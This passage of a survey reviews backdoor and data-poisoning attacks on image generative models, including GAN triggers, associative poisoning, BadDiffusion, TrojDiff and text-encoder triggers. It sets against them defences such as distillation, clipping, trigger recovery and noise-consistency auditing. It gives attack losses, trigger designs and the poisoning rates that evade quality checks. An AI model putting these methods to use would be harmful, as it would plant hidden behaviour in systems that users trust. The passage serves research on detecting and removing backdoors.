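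maximise ½E[log D(G(z))] + ½E[log D_bd(G(z_trigger))],

so it has to fool D on ordinary noise and D_bd on triggered noise. The trigger is a value of −100 in the last position of the noise vector. A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 will never produce that value in practice. The other values still vary, so the attacker can get many different target images.

The FID on ordinary noise stayed within about 2% of a clean GAN's on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. But in most tests the target set was part of the original data, such as the digits 0 to 4 or the female faces, which the generator had to learn anyway. In a harder test, a CIFAR-10 generator returned handwritten digits when given triggered noise. Its FID was 8.7 on ordinary noise and 4.6 on triggered noise, which Salem and colleagues report as 1.6% and 3.4% worse than clean GANs. For another test, they describe a FID of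 8.7 on CIFAR-10 as 1.25% better than a clean GAN. Differences this small are probably due to variation between training runs.

The same paper describes a backdoor in an autoencoder. The attacker puts a coloured square on copies of the training images and trains the model to return a target for these copies and reconstruct the unmarked images as usual. When the target was one fixed picture, the error on marked images was close to zero. When the target was the negative of the input, the mean squared error on marked CelebA images was 0.0036. The error on unmarked images was 0.0031, which is 0.0004 higher than a clean autoencoder's.

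Salem and colleagues warn that such a backdoor could bypass systems that use autoencoders to detect fraud. But both targets they tested would trigger an alarm based on reconstruction error, because they make the output very different from the input.

### Adding the target to the loss

The BAAAN attack on GANs requires the attacker to train a generator from the start. Rawat and colleagues looked for attacks that could also alter a finished one. They minimise

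L_stealth + λ‖G*(z_trigger) − x_target‖²,

where x_target is the target picture and λ sets how much weight fidelity gets. They tested three versions:

- TrAIL trains a generator from scratch and uses the ordinary GAN loss as L_stealth. The attacker needs the training data.
- ReD retrains a finished generator G. L_stealth is the average of ‖G*(z) − G(z)‖² over ordinary noise, so G's own images serve as the reference output and the attacker needs no training data.
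- ReX uses the same loss as ReD but freezes the original weights. The attacker adds new units alongside the existing ones and trains only those.

A very small generator can't meet both objectives. Suppose G(z) = z, where z is a single random number, and the attacker can only change the generator to G*(z) = wz. She wants the trigger z = 2 to produce 6. With λ = 1, she minimises (w − 1)² + (2w − 6)², and the best w is 2.6. The trigger then produces 5.2 instead of 6, and every ordinary output is 2.6 times its correct value. If she could add a second function that is zero except close to z = 2, she could hit the target and leave nearly all other outputs unchanged. A large network has enough adjustable weights to learn something like this. Rawat and colleagues found that any λ from 1 to 100 worked on their image GANs, which had over 2.3 million parameters, and they give the same explanation.

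They tested the attacks on DCGAN, an early GAN for small images, with 100 noise values and the devil's face as the target. The triggers were ordinary random draws, so a check for extreme noise values would miss them, though it would catch the −100 in BAAAN. In the table, distances are squared and summed over pixels, and the last two columns show how close a defender got to the target by sampling a million outputs or by following the gradient.

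| Data and attack | Distance to target on trigger | FID on ordinary noise | Closest of 1 million samples | Closest by gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | – | 7.7 | 1,820 | 821 |
| MNIST, BAAAN | 0.14 | 9.7 | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, TrAIL | 0.16 | 7.9 | 882 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, ReD | 0.01 | 7.0 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, ReX | 0.41 | 7.0 | 1,814 | 816 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | – | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
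| CIFAR-10, BAAAN | 1.0 | 54.3 | 337 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, TrAIL | 2.3 | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, ReD | 0.003 | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, ReX | 0.003 | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

All four attacks reproduced the icon almost exactly. ReD and ReX did so with practically no loss of clean performance and needed the least access. TrAIL was more sensitive to the choice of trigger. When the trigger was a vector of zeros, its FID on MNIST rose to 278, while ReD and ReX worked about as well as before.

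An attacker can also make a trigger produce a range of images instead of a single picture. Rawat and colleagues altered a digit generator to draw items of clothing whenever the first 50 noise values were zero. The clothing images had an FID of 0.97 with ReD and 3.7 with ReX, compared with 0.41 for a generator trained only on clothing.

### Why a million samples don't reveal the trigger

A neural network's output changes continuously with its input, so noise vectors very close to the trigger must also produce something close to the target. Unless the trigger lies outside the range of possible noise, the chance of drawing a suspicious image is therefore greater than zero, though it can be far too small to matter.

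Rawat and colleagues illustrate this with a trigger whose values are all positive. Suppose the attack is so imprecise that every noise vector with only positive values produces a suspicious image. Each value has a one in two chance of being positive, so a random vector of 100 values has a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, of producing a suspicious image. A defender who drew a million samples would have less than one chance in 10²⁴ of seeing one. In the experiments, the affected region was apparently small too, since the output changed quickly from digits to the devil's face as the noise approached the trigger.

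Following the gradient from a few random starting points worked much better. It recovered the target from the BAAAN, TrAIL and ReD generators but not from the ReX generators, where it got no closer than would be expected with a clean model. Rawat and colleagues suspect that the separation between old and new units makes the gradient vanish. They could find the trigger by searching for noise that strongly activates the new units, but a real defender wouldn't know which units were new.

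ReX has a different weakness. Because the old and new units don't interact in the middle layers, the weight matrices there contain large blocks of zeros, which a defender can spot without running the model. She would therefore need to both run a gradient search and inspect the weights.

The search results are also better than a real defender could expect, because Rawat and colleagues searched for the exact picture they had planted, a devil's face. A defender who doesn't know what to look for could instead search for outputs unlike the training images, as the paper suggests, but this may turn up many harmless oddities.

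### A stop sign in StyleGAN

The attack on StyleGAN shows that adding a backdoor can take little computation even when training the model took a lot. StyleGAN first turns 512 noise values into a vector of another 512 values, then feeds copies of this vector into 18 places in the network that draws the face. If the 18 vectors differ, this network can produce many pictures that aren't faces. Rawat and colleagues searched for 18 vectors that would make it draw a stop sign. They then replaced the copying step with a trainable layer that returns these vectors for the trigger noise and approximately the usual copies for other noise.

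The attack took less than a day on one GPU. The stop sign was recognisable but visibly flawed, and pixel values in ordinary faces changed by just over 2% on average. This version of ReX leaves no blocks of zeros, but comparing the model with the published StyleGAN design would reveal the new layer, which adds 4.7 million parameters, 18% of the original number, at a point where StyleGAN has none. Rawat and colleagues' conclusion that only a search of the outputs seems able to find this version is therefore probably too pessimistic.

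On WaveGAN, which generates short audio clips, the attackers made a piano-music generator return a drum sound for ten different triggers. ReD and ReX reproduced the drum equally well, but ReD distorted the ordinary piano clips far more, with a squared distance of 3,029 compared with 1.4 for ReX. ReD retrains all the weights, which evidently doesn't always preserve ordinary outputs as well as it did on small images.

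### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without finding it first. Rawat and colleagues trained a new generator to copy the outputs of each backdoored MNIST generator on ordinary random noise. This noise almost never includes the trigger, so the copy has no opportunity to learn the target. When given the trigger, the copies produced outputs at squared distances of 980 to 2,314 from the devil's face, so the backdoor was gone in all four cases. Ordinary outputs changed by only 12 to 24.

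This defence takes advantage of the attack's stealth. It also needs no clean data, unlike the distillation defence for deep clustering, which needed both clean images and a clean teacher. The drawback is that the victim has to train a new generator, which they were trying to avoid by downloading one. Rawat and colleagues warn that a pixel-by-pixel comparison may not be good enough for copying a model as large as StyleGAN.

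Pruning takes less computation. Switching off the half of one layer's units that were least active on ordinary noise spoiled the target image for TrAIL, ReD and ReX while changing ordinary outputs little. It hardly changed the target image for BAAAN.

### Changing how often two features occur together

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a generative model without controlling its training. In *Invisible Threats in the Data* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker can change only the training images, and adds an invisible string of text to them. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) is therefore too sweeping in its objection that every existing backdoor on generative models requires control over training. However, the attacker activates the 2024 backdoor by submitting an image, so it doesn't suit a generator that takes only noise.

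Associative poisoning alters only the training data and needs no trigger. It changes the statistical link between two features across all the images a generator produces. This could matter when people train other models on generated data. Mohus and colleagues give the example of a poisoned medical dataset that associates a diagnosis with one gender.

For two yes-or-no features, let a be the share of images with neither feature, b the share with only the second, c the share with only the first and d the share with both. The attack changes these to

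a + ε, b − ε, c − ε and d + ε.

The share of images with the first feature stays at c + d, since (c − ε) + (d + ε) = c + d. The second feature's share doesn't change either. The features occur together more often if ε is positive and less often if it is negative.

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures the link on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that the features are independent. It equals

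(ad − bc) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of images with each feature. After the attack, the numerator becomes ad − bc + ε and the denominator stays the same, so the correlation moves in proportion to ε.

In one example, Mohus and colleagues linked the CelebA labels "high cheekbones" and "male". They used the largest possible ε, 0.29, which leaves no images of men without high cheekbones.

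| Share of training images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Neither high cheekbones nor male | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Male only | 0.29 | 0 |
| High cheekbones only | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Both | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| High cheekbones in total | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Male in total | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The denominator is 0.246, so the correlation is −0.059/0.246 = −0.24 before the attack and 0.231/0.246 = 0.94 after it. A user who checked only how many faces were male and how many had high cheekbones would find nothing wrong, although the two labels now nearly always go together.

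### Three levels of detectability

To compare how well different attacks are hidden, Mohus and colleagues imagine a "dumb" detector that stores some statistics of the clean dataset and checks whether they have changed. A Level-0 attack changes the number of samples, so the detector only has to store one number. A Level-1 attack changes how often a single feature occurs, so the detector needs the frequency of every feature to catch it. A Level-2 attack, such as associative poisoning, changes only how often two features occur together, so the detector needs the joint frequencies of every pair.

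By this measure, adding copies of a devil's face to a dataset is a Level-0 attack, and replacing existing images with them would be Level-1 if the detector had a suitable feature to count. The levels don't apply to ReD or ReX because those attacks don't change the data.

The number of feature pairs grows only with the square of the number of features, though Mohus and colleagues say that the work grows exponentially and that a Level-2 detector is infeasible in practice. CelebA's 40 labelled attributes form 780 pairs, which a computer can count over the 121,599 training images in seconds. Their stronger argument is that an attacker may choose features that nobody has labelled, such as the background colour and the direction of the light, and no detector can list every feature an image might have. The defender also needs reliable statistics from clean data, which she may not have.

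### What the generators learned

Mohus and colleagues tested Diffusion-GAN, a GAN that adds noise to images during training, and DDPM-IP, a diffusion model. They trained ten clean and ten poisoned models per configuration, each with a different random seed, on faces from CelebA or food photographs from Recipe1M. They then used classifiers to label the features in the generated images. Every change in correlation in the table is statistically significant. FID compares each model's images with its own training data.

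| Features | Model | Correlation, clean model | Correlation, poisoned model | FID after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, lipstick | GAN | 0.13 | 0.48 | higher |
| High cheekbones, male | GAN | −0.14 | 0.44 | higher |
| Open mouth, lipstick | Diffusion | 0.02 | 0.20 | no significant change |
| High cheekbones, male | Diffusion | −0.06 | 0.16 | no significant change |
| Olive oil, eggs | GAN | −0.14 | −0.12 | no significant change |
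| Vanilla extract, baking soda | GAN | 0.00 | 0.28 | lower |

The generators reproduced only part of the poisoned association. When the training data had the shares in the example, the correlation between cheekbones and male faces rose by 1.18 in the data, by 0.58 in the GAN's images and by 0.22 in the diffusion model's. The diffusion model trained on clean data also reproduced little of the natural correlation of −0.24, so diffusion may not be more resistant to poisoning as such. Mohus and colleagues suggest that generators learn to make convincing images but match the data's statistics less exactly as a result, and that classifier errors may hide some of the effect.

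The attack was less reliable on features that vary continuously. Mohus and colleagues tried to strengthen or weaken the links between the average amounts of red, green and blue in an image. Only one of six such attacks on the GAN had a significant effect. On the diffusion model, an attempt to strengthen the link between green and blue significantly weakened it.

### Is the attack stealthy?

In the cheekbones example, the attacker swaps 35,085 images of men without high cheekbones for images of women without them, and 35,085 images of women with high cheekbones for images of men with them. These 70,170 images make up 58% of the training set. Replacing that many requires about as much control over the dataset as its publisher has. A victim with another copy of CelebA will see at once that most of the images have changed.

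It is also unclear where so many replacements would come from. Mohus and colleagues take them from a held-out set, which makes up 20% of CelebA, or about 40,500 images. If 13% of these show men with high cheekbones, the attacker has about 5,300 replacements and would have to use each one between six and seven times on average. The researchers acknowledge that the held-out set limits the attack if images can't be reused. If images can be reused, a simple check for duplicates would expose the attack.

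Smaller poisoning rates are more realistic. Mohus and colleagues gave the attacker control of 5% to 30% of the training data and tried to link open mouths with lipstick in the GAN's images. The correlation rose with the attacker's share. With ten models at each poisoning rate, the difference from clean models was significant from 10% (about 12,000 images) upwards, but not at 5%.

The formula shows why replacing a small share of the images has a limited effect. In the cheekbones example, replacing 1% raises ε by 0.005 and the correlation by only about 0.02. Replacing 10% would raise the correlation by about 0.2, from −0.24 to roughly −0.04, and the generator would probably pass on only part of that. Such a change would be hard to notice but would also do much less harm. Anyone who calculated the correlation between two labels would notice a value of 0.94.

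The evidence that generated images look normal is mixed. Mohus and colleagues found no significant change in how often any single yes-or-no feature appeared, but the models varied so much that the test could have missed a fairly large shift. Across the twenty GANs in the cheekbones test, the share of faces with high cheekbones ranged from 6% to 51% and was below 22% in more than half of them, compared with 45% in the training data. The researchers' significance tests show a higher FID for poisoned GANs on both pairs of facial features, although they describe the scores of clean and poisoned models as "nearly identical". They reasonably argue that a victim would have no clean model for comparison and so wouldn't notice the difference.

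Existing defences against poisoning mostly look for individual samples that seem out of place. They are unlikely to help here, because each replacement is a genuine photograph. Mohus and colleagues propose calculating the association between every pair of labelled features and resampling the data to break any associations that look extreme. This should catch the strongest attacks, but it could also remove real associations, some of which may be stronger than the ones an attacker added.

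### Older models and newer ones

The GANs in these backdoor experiments date from 2020 or earlier. Associative poisoning is more recent, but that study used two generators from 2022 and 2023, trained on images of only 64 by 64 pixels. The results therefore don't directly show how vulnerable the image generators of 2025 and 2026 are.

Larger networks should make the retraining attacks easier in one respect, because they have more room to store a target without disturbing their other outputs. Many newer generators are diffusion models. An attacker can put a trigger in the noise or in the text prompt, if there is one, but the backdoor has to work through the whole denoising process.

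More accurate models could be more vulnerable to associative poisoning, because a model that reproduces the statistics of its training data more faithfully should also reproduce a false association more faithfully. Larger training sets make the attack harder. Ten percent of a billion images is 100 million, which few attackers could supply. But a company that adapts a finished generator to its own products may use only a few thousand images, and ten percent of those would be a few hundred.

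## Diffusion models: backdoors in the denoising process

*How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) introduced BadDiffusion, which alters the noise-adding process that the model learns to reverse so that the backdoor works through the whole denoising process. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) alters the same process in a different way. Both attacks require control over training. An attacker who puts the trigger in a text prompt has more options and may need to change only a small part of the model.

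### Adding noise and removing it

Both studies attack DDPM, an early and widely copied diffusion model. Its training mixes each image x_0 with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε.

As the step number t rises, ᾱ_t falls from 1 to almost 0, so the last x_t is practically pure noise. At ᾱ_t = 0.25, the image has a weight of 0.5 and the noise a weight of 0.866. A network ε_θ receives x_t and t and predicts the noise, and training minimises

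‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

To generate an image, a procedure called the sampler starts from pure noise and works backwards:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t·z.

Here α_t is ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, which is slightly below 1, and z is fresh noise with a small weight σ_t. Each step subtracts a little of the predicted noise and rescales the result.

### BadDiffusion: a path from the trigger to the target

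For poisoned examples, Chou and colleagues replace the training image with the attacker's target y and mix in a trigger image r:

x'_t = √ᾱ_t·y + (1−√ᾱ_t)·r + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε.

At ᾱ_t = 0.25, the weights are 0.5 for the target, 0.5 for the trigger and 0.866 for the noise. As ᾱ_t falls from 1 to almost 0, the mixture changes from the target alone to only the trigger and the noise.

Subtracting r from both sides shows why the process can run backwards:

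x'_t − r = √ᾱ_t·(y − r) + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε.

This is the ordinary process for the image y − r, with every value shifted by r. Subtracting r and then denoising leads back to y − r, and adding r gives y.

The victim's sampler makes no allowance for the shift, so the attacker trains the network to compensate. Matching the sampler's formula to the shifted process shows that the network has to predict

ε + c_t·r, where c_t = (1−√α_t)·√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1−α_t).

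Because α_t is close to 1, c_t is about half of √(1−ᾱ_t), or 0.43 at ᾱ_t = 0.25. If a pixel is 0.8 in the target and −0.4 in the trigger, and ε is 0.3, its noisy value is 0.46 and the network should predict 0.3 − 0.17 = 0.13. The standard sampler subtracts this prediction, which removes some of the trigger along with the noise. If the sampler starts from noise plus the trigger, it ends at the target.

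In training, r is an ordinary photograph that varies between examples, with the trigger pasted on. At generation time, the attacker adds only the trigger pattern to the noise. Clean examples keep the usual loss, so the model still works normally without the trigger.

Chou and colleagues assume a victim who downloads the model, checks its FID and runs it with the standard sampler. As with a backdoored GAN, the attacker needs some control over the starting noise. The attack is more realistic in image repair, because the user supplies a damaged picture for the model to restore. In that test, the model turned pictures containing the trigger into the target and repaired other pictures as usual.

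### How much poisoned data BadDiffusion needs

Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public CIFAR-10 model for 50 passes through the data. The triggers were a grey box and a stop sign, and one target was a picture of a hat. The error in the table is the mean squared difference from the target over 10,000 triggered images.

| Poisoning rate | Grey box to hat, error / FID | Stop sign to hat, error / FID |
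|---|---|---|
| None | 0.241 / 14.8 | 0.241 / 14.8 |
| 5% | 0.158 / 8.5 | 0.080 / 8.3 |
| 10% | 0.007 / 8.8 | 0.004 / 7.6 |
| 20% | below 0.0001 / 8.9 | 0.0005 / 8.2 |
| 50% | below 0.0001 / 10.3 | below 0.0001 / 7.8 |
| 90% | below 0.0001 / 19.1 | below 0.0001 / 7.8 |

The paper concludes that a poisoning rate of 5% is enough in most settings, but that seems too optimistic for fine-tuning. Across all ten combinations of trigger and target, the error at 5% was 30% to 68% of a clean model's. At 10%, the attack clearly worked. But longer training can compensate for a lower poisoning rate. A model trained from scratch for 400 passes reproduced the hat almost perfectly at 5%, although its FID was 18.0.

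The backdoored models often had a better FID than the model they started from, but their 50 extra passes of training could explain the improvement. The right comparison is with a clean model given the same extra training. The paper reports that model's FID as 28.59 and calls this better than 14.83, but a lower FID is better, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

On CelebA-HQ, a set of larger portraits, the trigger was a pair of glasses and the target was a cat. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the error fell from 0.385 to 0.003 and FID improved from 8.4 to 7.4.

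### TrojDiff: a different starting noise

Chen and colleagues weaken the noise to make room for the trigger. Their altered process is

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·((1−γ)·r + γ·ε),

where x_0 is now a target image and γ sets the balance between trigger and noise. It ends in noise centred on (1−γ)·r instead of zero. The table compares the weights in the two attacks, with γ = 0.6 for TrojDiff.

| ᾱ_t | BadDiffusion: target / trigger / noise | TrojDiff: target / trigger / noise |
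|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 0 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.4 / 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 / 0.5 / 0.87 | 0.5 / 0.35 / 0.52 |
| 0.81 | 0.9 / 0.1 / 0.44 | 0.9 / 0.17 / 0.26 |
| 1 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |

TrojDiff trains the network to predict ε alone. The standard sampler would leave the trigger's contribution in the image, so TrojDiff uses a modified sampler that subtracts it. To use the backdoor, the attacker must therefore control the sampling code as well as the training. BadDiffusion is more practical against a victim who runs her own software.

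TrojDiff can make a trigger produce a single picture, a class of images that the model already generates, or a class from outside its training data. The error for a single picture was as low as about 0.0001. The attack's success rate was always above 98% for an outside class and reached 96.9% for an existing class on CelebA. Chen and colleagues report almost no loss of performance when the trigger is absent.

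When the target is an existing class, the attacker doesn't have to add or alter any training images. She mixes the images of that class with triggered noise in addition to ordinary noise. Inspecting the dataset would not reveal the attack, because it is entirely in the training code.

### Changing the sampler

Many users replace DDPM's sampler with a faster one such as DDIM, which can skip steps and usually adds no fresh noise between them. Switching to DDIM disrupts BadDiffusion. With a stop sign as both trigger and target and a poisoning rate of 10%, the error rose from 0.009 with the original sampler to 0.128 with DDIM. A clean model's error was 0.148, so the backdoor had almost disappeared.

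Chou and colleagues blame the different assumptions behind the faster samplers. In the equations, a sampler that adds no fresh noise follows the shifted process only if the network predicts about √(1−ᾱ_t) times the trigger, twice as much as for DDPM. With such a sampler, a network trained for DDPM therefore removes too little of the trigger at each step.

VillanDiffusion, a later paper by the same three researchers, generalises the loss to other samplers, other families of diffusion models and models that take a text prompt. An attacker can train the backdoor for the sampler she expects the victim to use.

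Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of nine attacks and four defences, found that VillanDiffusion's error rose from 0.03 to 0.14 with three faster samplers. They probably reused one model for all these tests, because their settings list only the version of the loss for samplers that add fresh noise, and they report no extra training time. If so, the result shows that a backdoor built for one kind of sampler works poorly with another, not that VillanDiffusion fails when the attacker correctly guesses the kind of sampler. TrojDiff did equally well with DDIM, as expected when a modified sampler removes the trigger.

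### The noise-trigger attacks side by side

Lin and colleagues trained four attacks on CIFAR-10 with a cartoon cat as the target and a poisoning rate of 10%. InviBackdoor is a variant that optimises the trigger to be hard to see.

| Attack | Error on triggered noise | FID on ordinary noise | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | 0.020 | 18.2 | 1.1 hours |
| VillanDiffusion | 0.030 | 13.5 | 1.1 hours |
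| TrojDiff | 0.070 | 19.7 | 23 hours |
| InviBackdoor | 0.095 | 58.2 | 9 hours |

At 30% poisoning, the errors of BadDiffusion and VillanDiffusion fell below 0.0001 with hardly any change in FID. Hiding the trigger worsened both measures, since InviBackdoor had the highest error and by far the worst FID.

The comparison is uneven because TrojDiff had a different trigger and ten times as many passes through the data as BadDiffusion. TrojDiff's error also stayed at 0.07 for every poisoning rate from 10% to 90%, which is hundreds of times the best figure in the original paper. Lin and colleagues suggest that TrojDiff is stable because it adds poisoned data instead of replacing clean data. This might explain why the error didn't change, but not why it was so high. The high error might come from a fixed difference in how the two programs scale the target image.

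The benchmark also failed to reproduce BadDiffusion's results on CelebA-HQ. At a poisoning rate of 50%, the original study reported an error below 0.0001 and an FID of 7.5, while Lin and colleagues got 0.26 and 57.4. They trained for half as many passes over the data, with 4 images per batch instead of 64. With an FID that poor, training probably went badly in general, so the result is weak evidence that larger images resist the attack.

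### Backdoors in text-to-image models

In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. The denoising network uses these embeddings at every step through cross-attention layers, which link words to parts of the image. An attacker can plant a backdoor at any of these points, and a user can activate it by typing a prompt that contains the trigger.

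BiBadDiff is the only data-only attack in the benchmark. The attacker supplies images with false captions and leaves the training procedure alone. (Nightshade, which also works through captioned images, needs no trigger.) The other attacks require the model's weights and a way to pass the altered model on:

- BadT2I trains the denoising network to treat a triggered prompt like another prompt, using a clean copy of the model as a guide. Although its authors describe it as data poisoning, the attacker also controls the loss.
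- RickRolling retrains only the text encoder. The trigger is a lookalike character, such as "ô" in place of "o".
- Personalisation attacks misuse methods for teaching a model a new concept from a few pictures. Textual inversion learns an embedding for a new word, while DreamBooth retrains the network.
- EvilEdit calculates new values for some cross-attention weights and needs no training data.

VillanDiffusion's text version also trains the model. In the benchmark, the trained model returned the target picture for the trigger phrase "latte coffee" with an error of only 0.001, but the attack poisoned the entire dataset and took 29 hours.

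Lin and colleagues tried to make Stable Diffusion 1.5 draw a cat when a prompt containing the trigger asked for a dog. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o check each picture for a cat and for everything else in the prompt.

| Attack | Training samples | Time | Cat appears | Rest of prompt preserved | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 25,600 | 5 minutes | 96.8% | 5.5% | 19.3 |
| Textual inversion | 6 | 39 minutes | 88.7% | 30.3% | 18.4 |
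| EvilEdit | 0 | 17 seconds | 61.1% | 85.3% | 17.7 |
| DreamBooth | 6 | 44 minutes | 51.3% | 60.2% | 38.3 |
| BadT2I | 500 | 3.8 hours | 40.3% | 82.2% | 18.0 |

RickRolling produced the most cats but lost nearly everything else in the prompts, largely because the attacker trained the encoder to treat any triggered prompt as "A photo of a cat". A user who asked for a dog on a beach would notice that the beach was missing as well as the dog. EvilEdit is harder to spot and takes only seconds, but it failed on more than a third of the prompts.

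BadT2I did much better when the target didn't contradict the prompt. It added a small picture to the corner of 99.6% of images and turned 91.3% black and white, preserving about 90% of the other content in both tests.

BiBadDiff placed its picture in only 34.1% of images, and its FID was 105. Lin and colleagues suggest that it suits short captions such as "A photo of a [class name]", while their test used longer ones. This result matters most for models trained on images from the web, because an outsider can't rewrite the loss or edit the weights. But BiBadDiff is just one attack that changes only the training data, and a better one might do more damage.

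Stable Diffusion 2.0 was harder to attack in most tests. BadT2I's success rate at replacing dogs fell from 40.3% to 8.3% and DreamBooth's from 51.3% to 4.4%, but the black-and-white attacks worked almost as well as before. The version 2.0 entries for BadT2I's corner picture and textual inversion are suspect because they have identical scores for both success and preserved content.

### Clipping the image at every step

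At each step, a defender can estimate the finished image from the predicted noise, then clip the estimate to the valid pixel range of −1 to 1. Chou and colleagues discovered by accident that this weakens BadDiffusion. At a poisoning rate of 20%, clipping raised the error for the hat target image from about 0.00001 to 0.109, while FID stayed at 8.9.

They suspect that clipping reduces the trigger's influence, and the equations support this. A backdoored network's estimate of the finished image is not y but roughly

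y + (1−√ᾱ_t)²/(2√ᾱ_t)·r.

Near the start of generation, when ᾱ_t is 0.0001, the extra term is 49 times the trigger. For the pixel in the earlier example, the estimate is about −19. Clipping changes it to −1, which discards most of the correction the backdoor depends on.

Clipping gives incomplete protection. For a target with a pattern in one corner, the error between the output and the target after clipping was 0.079 for a clean model, 0.050 at a poisoning rate of 20% and 0.027 at 70%, so the output moved closer to the target as the poisoning rate rose. Chou and colleagues also warn that an attacker could adapt to the defence.

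### Recovering the trigger

A defender can also search for the trigger itself. A backdoored network adds a multiple of the trigger to its noise prediction, so the defender can look for a pattern that shifts the output in this way at every step. Elijah does this, then retrains the model so that the recovered trigger has no effect.

In tests by Lin and colleagues, Elijah raised BadDiffusion's error from 0.02 to 0.36 and barely worsened FID. It raised VillanDiffusion's error by 0.13. It raised TrojDiff's error by only 0.04 and worsened FID by 11.7 points. Elijah had no effect on InviBackdoor's trigger, although the retraining improved that model's poor FID by 39 points.

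TERD also recovers the trigger and uses it to detect triggered noise. It correctly classified every input for BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion and TrojDiff. These visible triggers are easy to detect once the defender knows where to look. For example, a grey box of 14 by 14 pixels shifts 588 colour values in the same direction. If the shift is 0.5, their average is 12 standard deviations from zero, the average expected for ordinary noise.

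A service that samples its own starting noise can block triggers in that noise without detecting them, unless users can also upload images for the model to edit. This does not block triggers in the prompt.

### Defences against triggers in the prompt

T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each word affects each part of the image. Some triggers make the maps for all the words look alike. Lin and colleagues saw this with VillanDiffusion, which produces a fixed picture, but not with EvilEdit, which leaves most of the image unchanged.

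T2IShield can also remove a backdoor by editing the suspected trigger out of the model. In the dog-and-cat test, this reduced the success of all five attacks to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on clean prompts to zero in every case. Either the edit ruined the models or something went wrong in the test, so the result is not evidence that the defence works.

A less compute-intensive defence rewrites the prompt before the model processes it. Lin and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, which cut the success rate of textual inversion from 88.7% to 40.0% and that of EvilEdit from 61.1% to 45.0%. RickRolling's success rate rose slightly, and BadT2I's rose from 40.3% to 83.3%. Synonym replacement is poorly suited to these two attacks, whose triggers are a lookalike letter and an invisible space character, respectively. The defence can also replace lookalike letters, which would be a fairer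 test against RickRolling.

### Watching for jumps in the predicted noise

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for an auditor who can't inspect a company's model but can see the noise it predicts at each step. The predictions at neighbouring steps are similar with a clean prompt, but a trigger makes them change sharply at certain steps because it pulls the image away from its normal path.

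The auditor first records the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions for 500 clean prompts. She flags a new prompt if, at any monitored step, the difference exceeds

μ_t + k_t·σ_t,

where μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation for clean prompts at that step. The multiplier k_t runs from 2.5 where clean prompts vary most to 6 where they vary least. It needs to be fairly high because the auditor checks about 30 steps per prompt. With a multiplier of 2.5 throughout, normally distributed and independent differences would cause false alarms on about 18% of clean prompts.

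Wang and colleagues tested the method on equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. NaviT2I, the strongest earlier method they tested, looks for unusual activity inside the network at the first step.

| Attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | NaviT2I accuracy | Noise-consistency accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 91.4% | 93.8% |
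| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| DreamBooth | 52.7% | 74.9% |
| EvilEdit | 63.4% | 74.4% |

The EvilEdit result may be better than it looks, because the backdoor produced its target for only 46.8% of triggered prompts and some of the missed prompts may have generated ordinary images. That explanation doesn't work for DreamBooth, which succeeded 92.9% of the time. On SDXL, a larger model, accuracy fell to 66.4% for EvilEdit and 67.7% for DreamBooth.

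Detection also gets worse if a user changes the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the image. The noise then differs from the clean records even without a trigger, so the auditor needs separate records for each setting. An attacker who knows the method can train the model to keep neighbouring predictions similar. This made detection less accurate but visibly damaged the images. Confining BadT2I's backdoor to the last 40% of the denoising, which the auditor doesn't monitor, stopped the attack from working at all.

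To remove a backdoor, the company takes one flagged prompt and has a language model write 100 longer versions that still contain it. A clean reference model generates an image for each. The company then retrains its own model to denoise these images correctly under the triggered prompts, and to respond differently to images from the backdoored model. The retraining covers only the part of the denoising process where the jumps occurred. This takes about three minutes on one GPU, and nobody has to identify the trigger.

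| Attack | Success before / after removal | FID on clean prompts before / after |
|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-character trigger | 100% / 0% | 39.3 / 43.5 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | 100% / 0% | 41.2 / 46.6 |
| EvilEdit | 46.8% / 4% | 36.3 / 44.4 |
| DreamBooth | 92.9% / 2% | 54.8 / 35.1 |

Quality fell in three of the four models, but the average FID hardly changed because the retraining repaired the fourth, which DreamBooth had badly damaged.

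The removal method can't start until someone has used the trigger and the auditor has detected it. It also needs a reference model that responds normally to the flagged prompt. In these experiments, the reference was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that the attacks had altered. A company with such a copy could switch to it, unless its own version had abilities worth keeping. The tests on SDXL are more informative because the reference was still Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and smaller model. The attacks' success rates again fell to between 0% and 5.5%, with a slightly worse FID on clean prompts in all four models.

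## Text-to-image models: images altered to disrupt training on them

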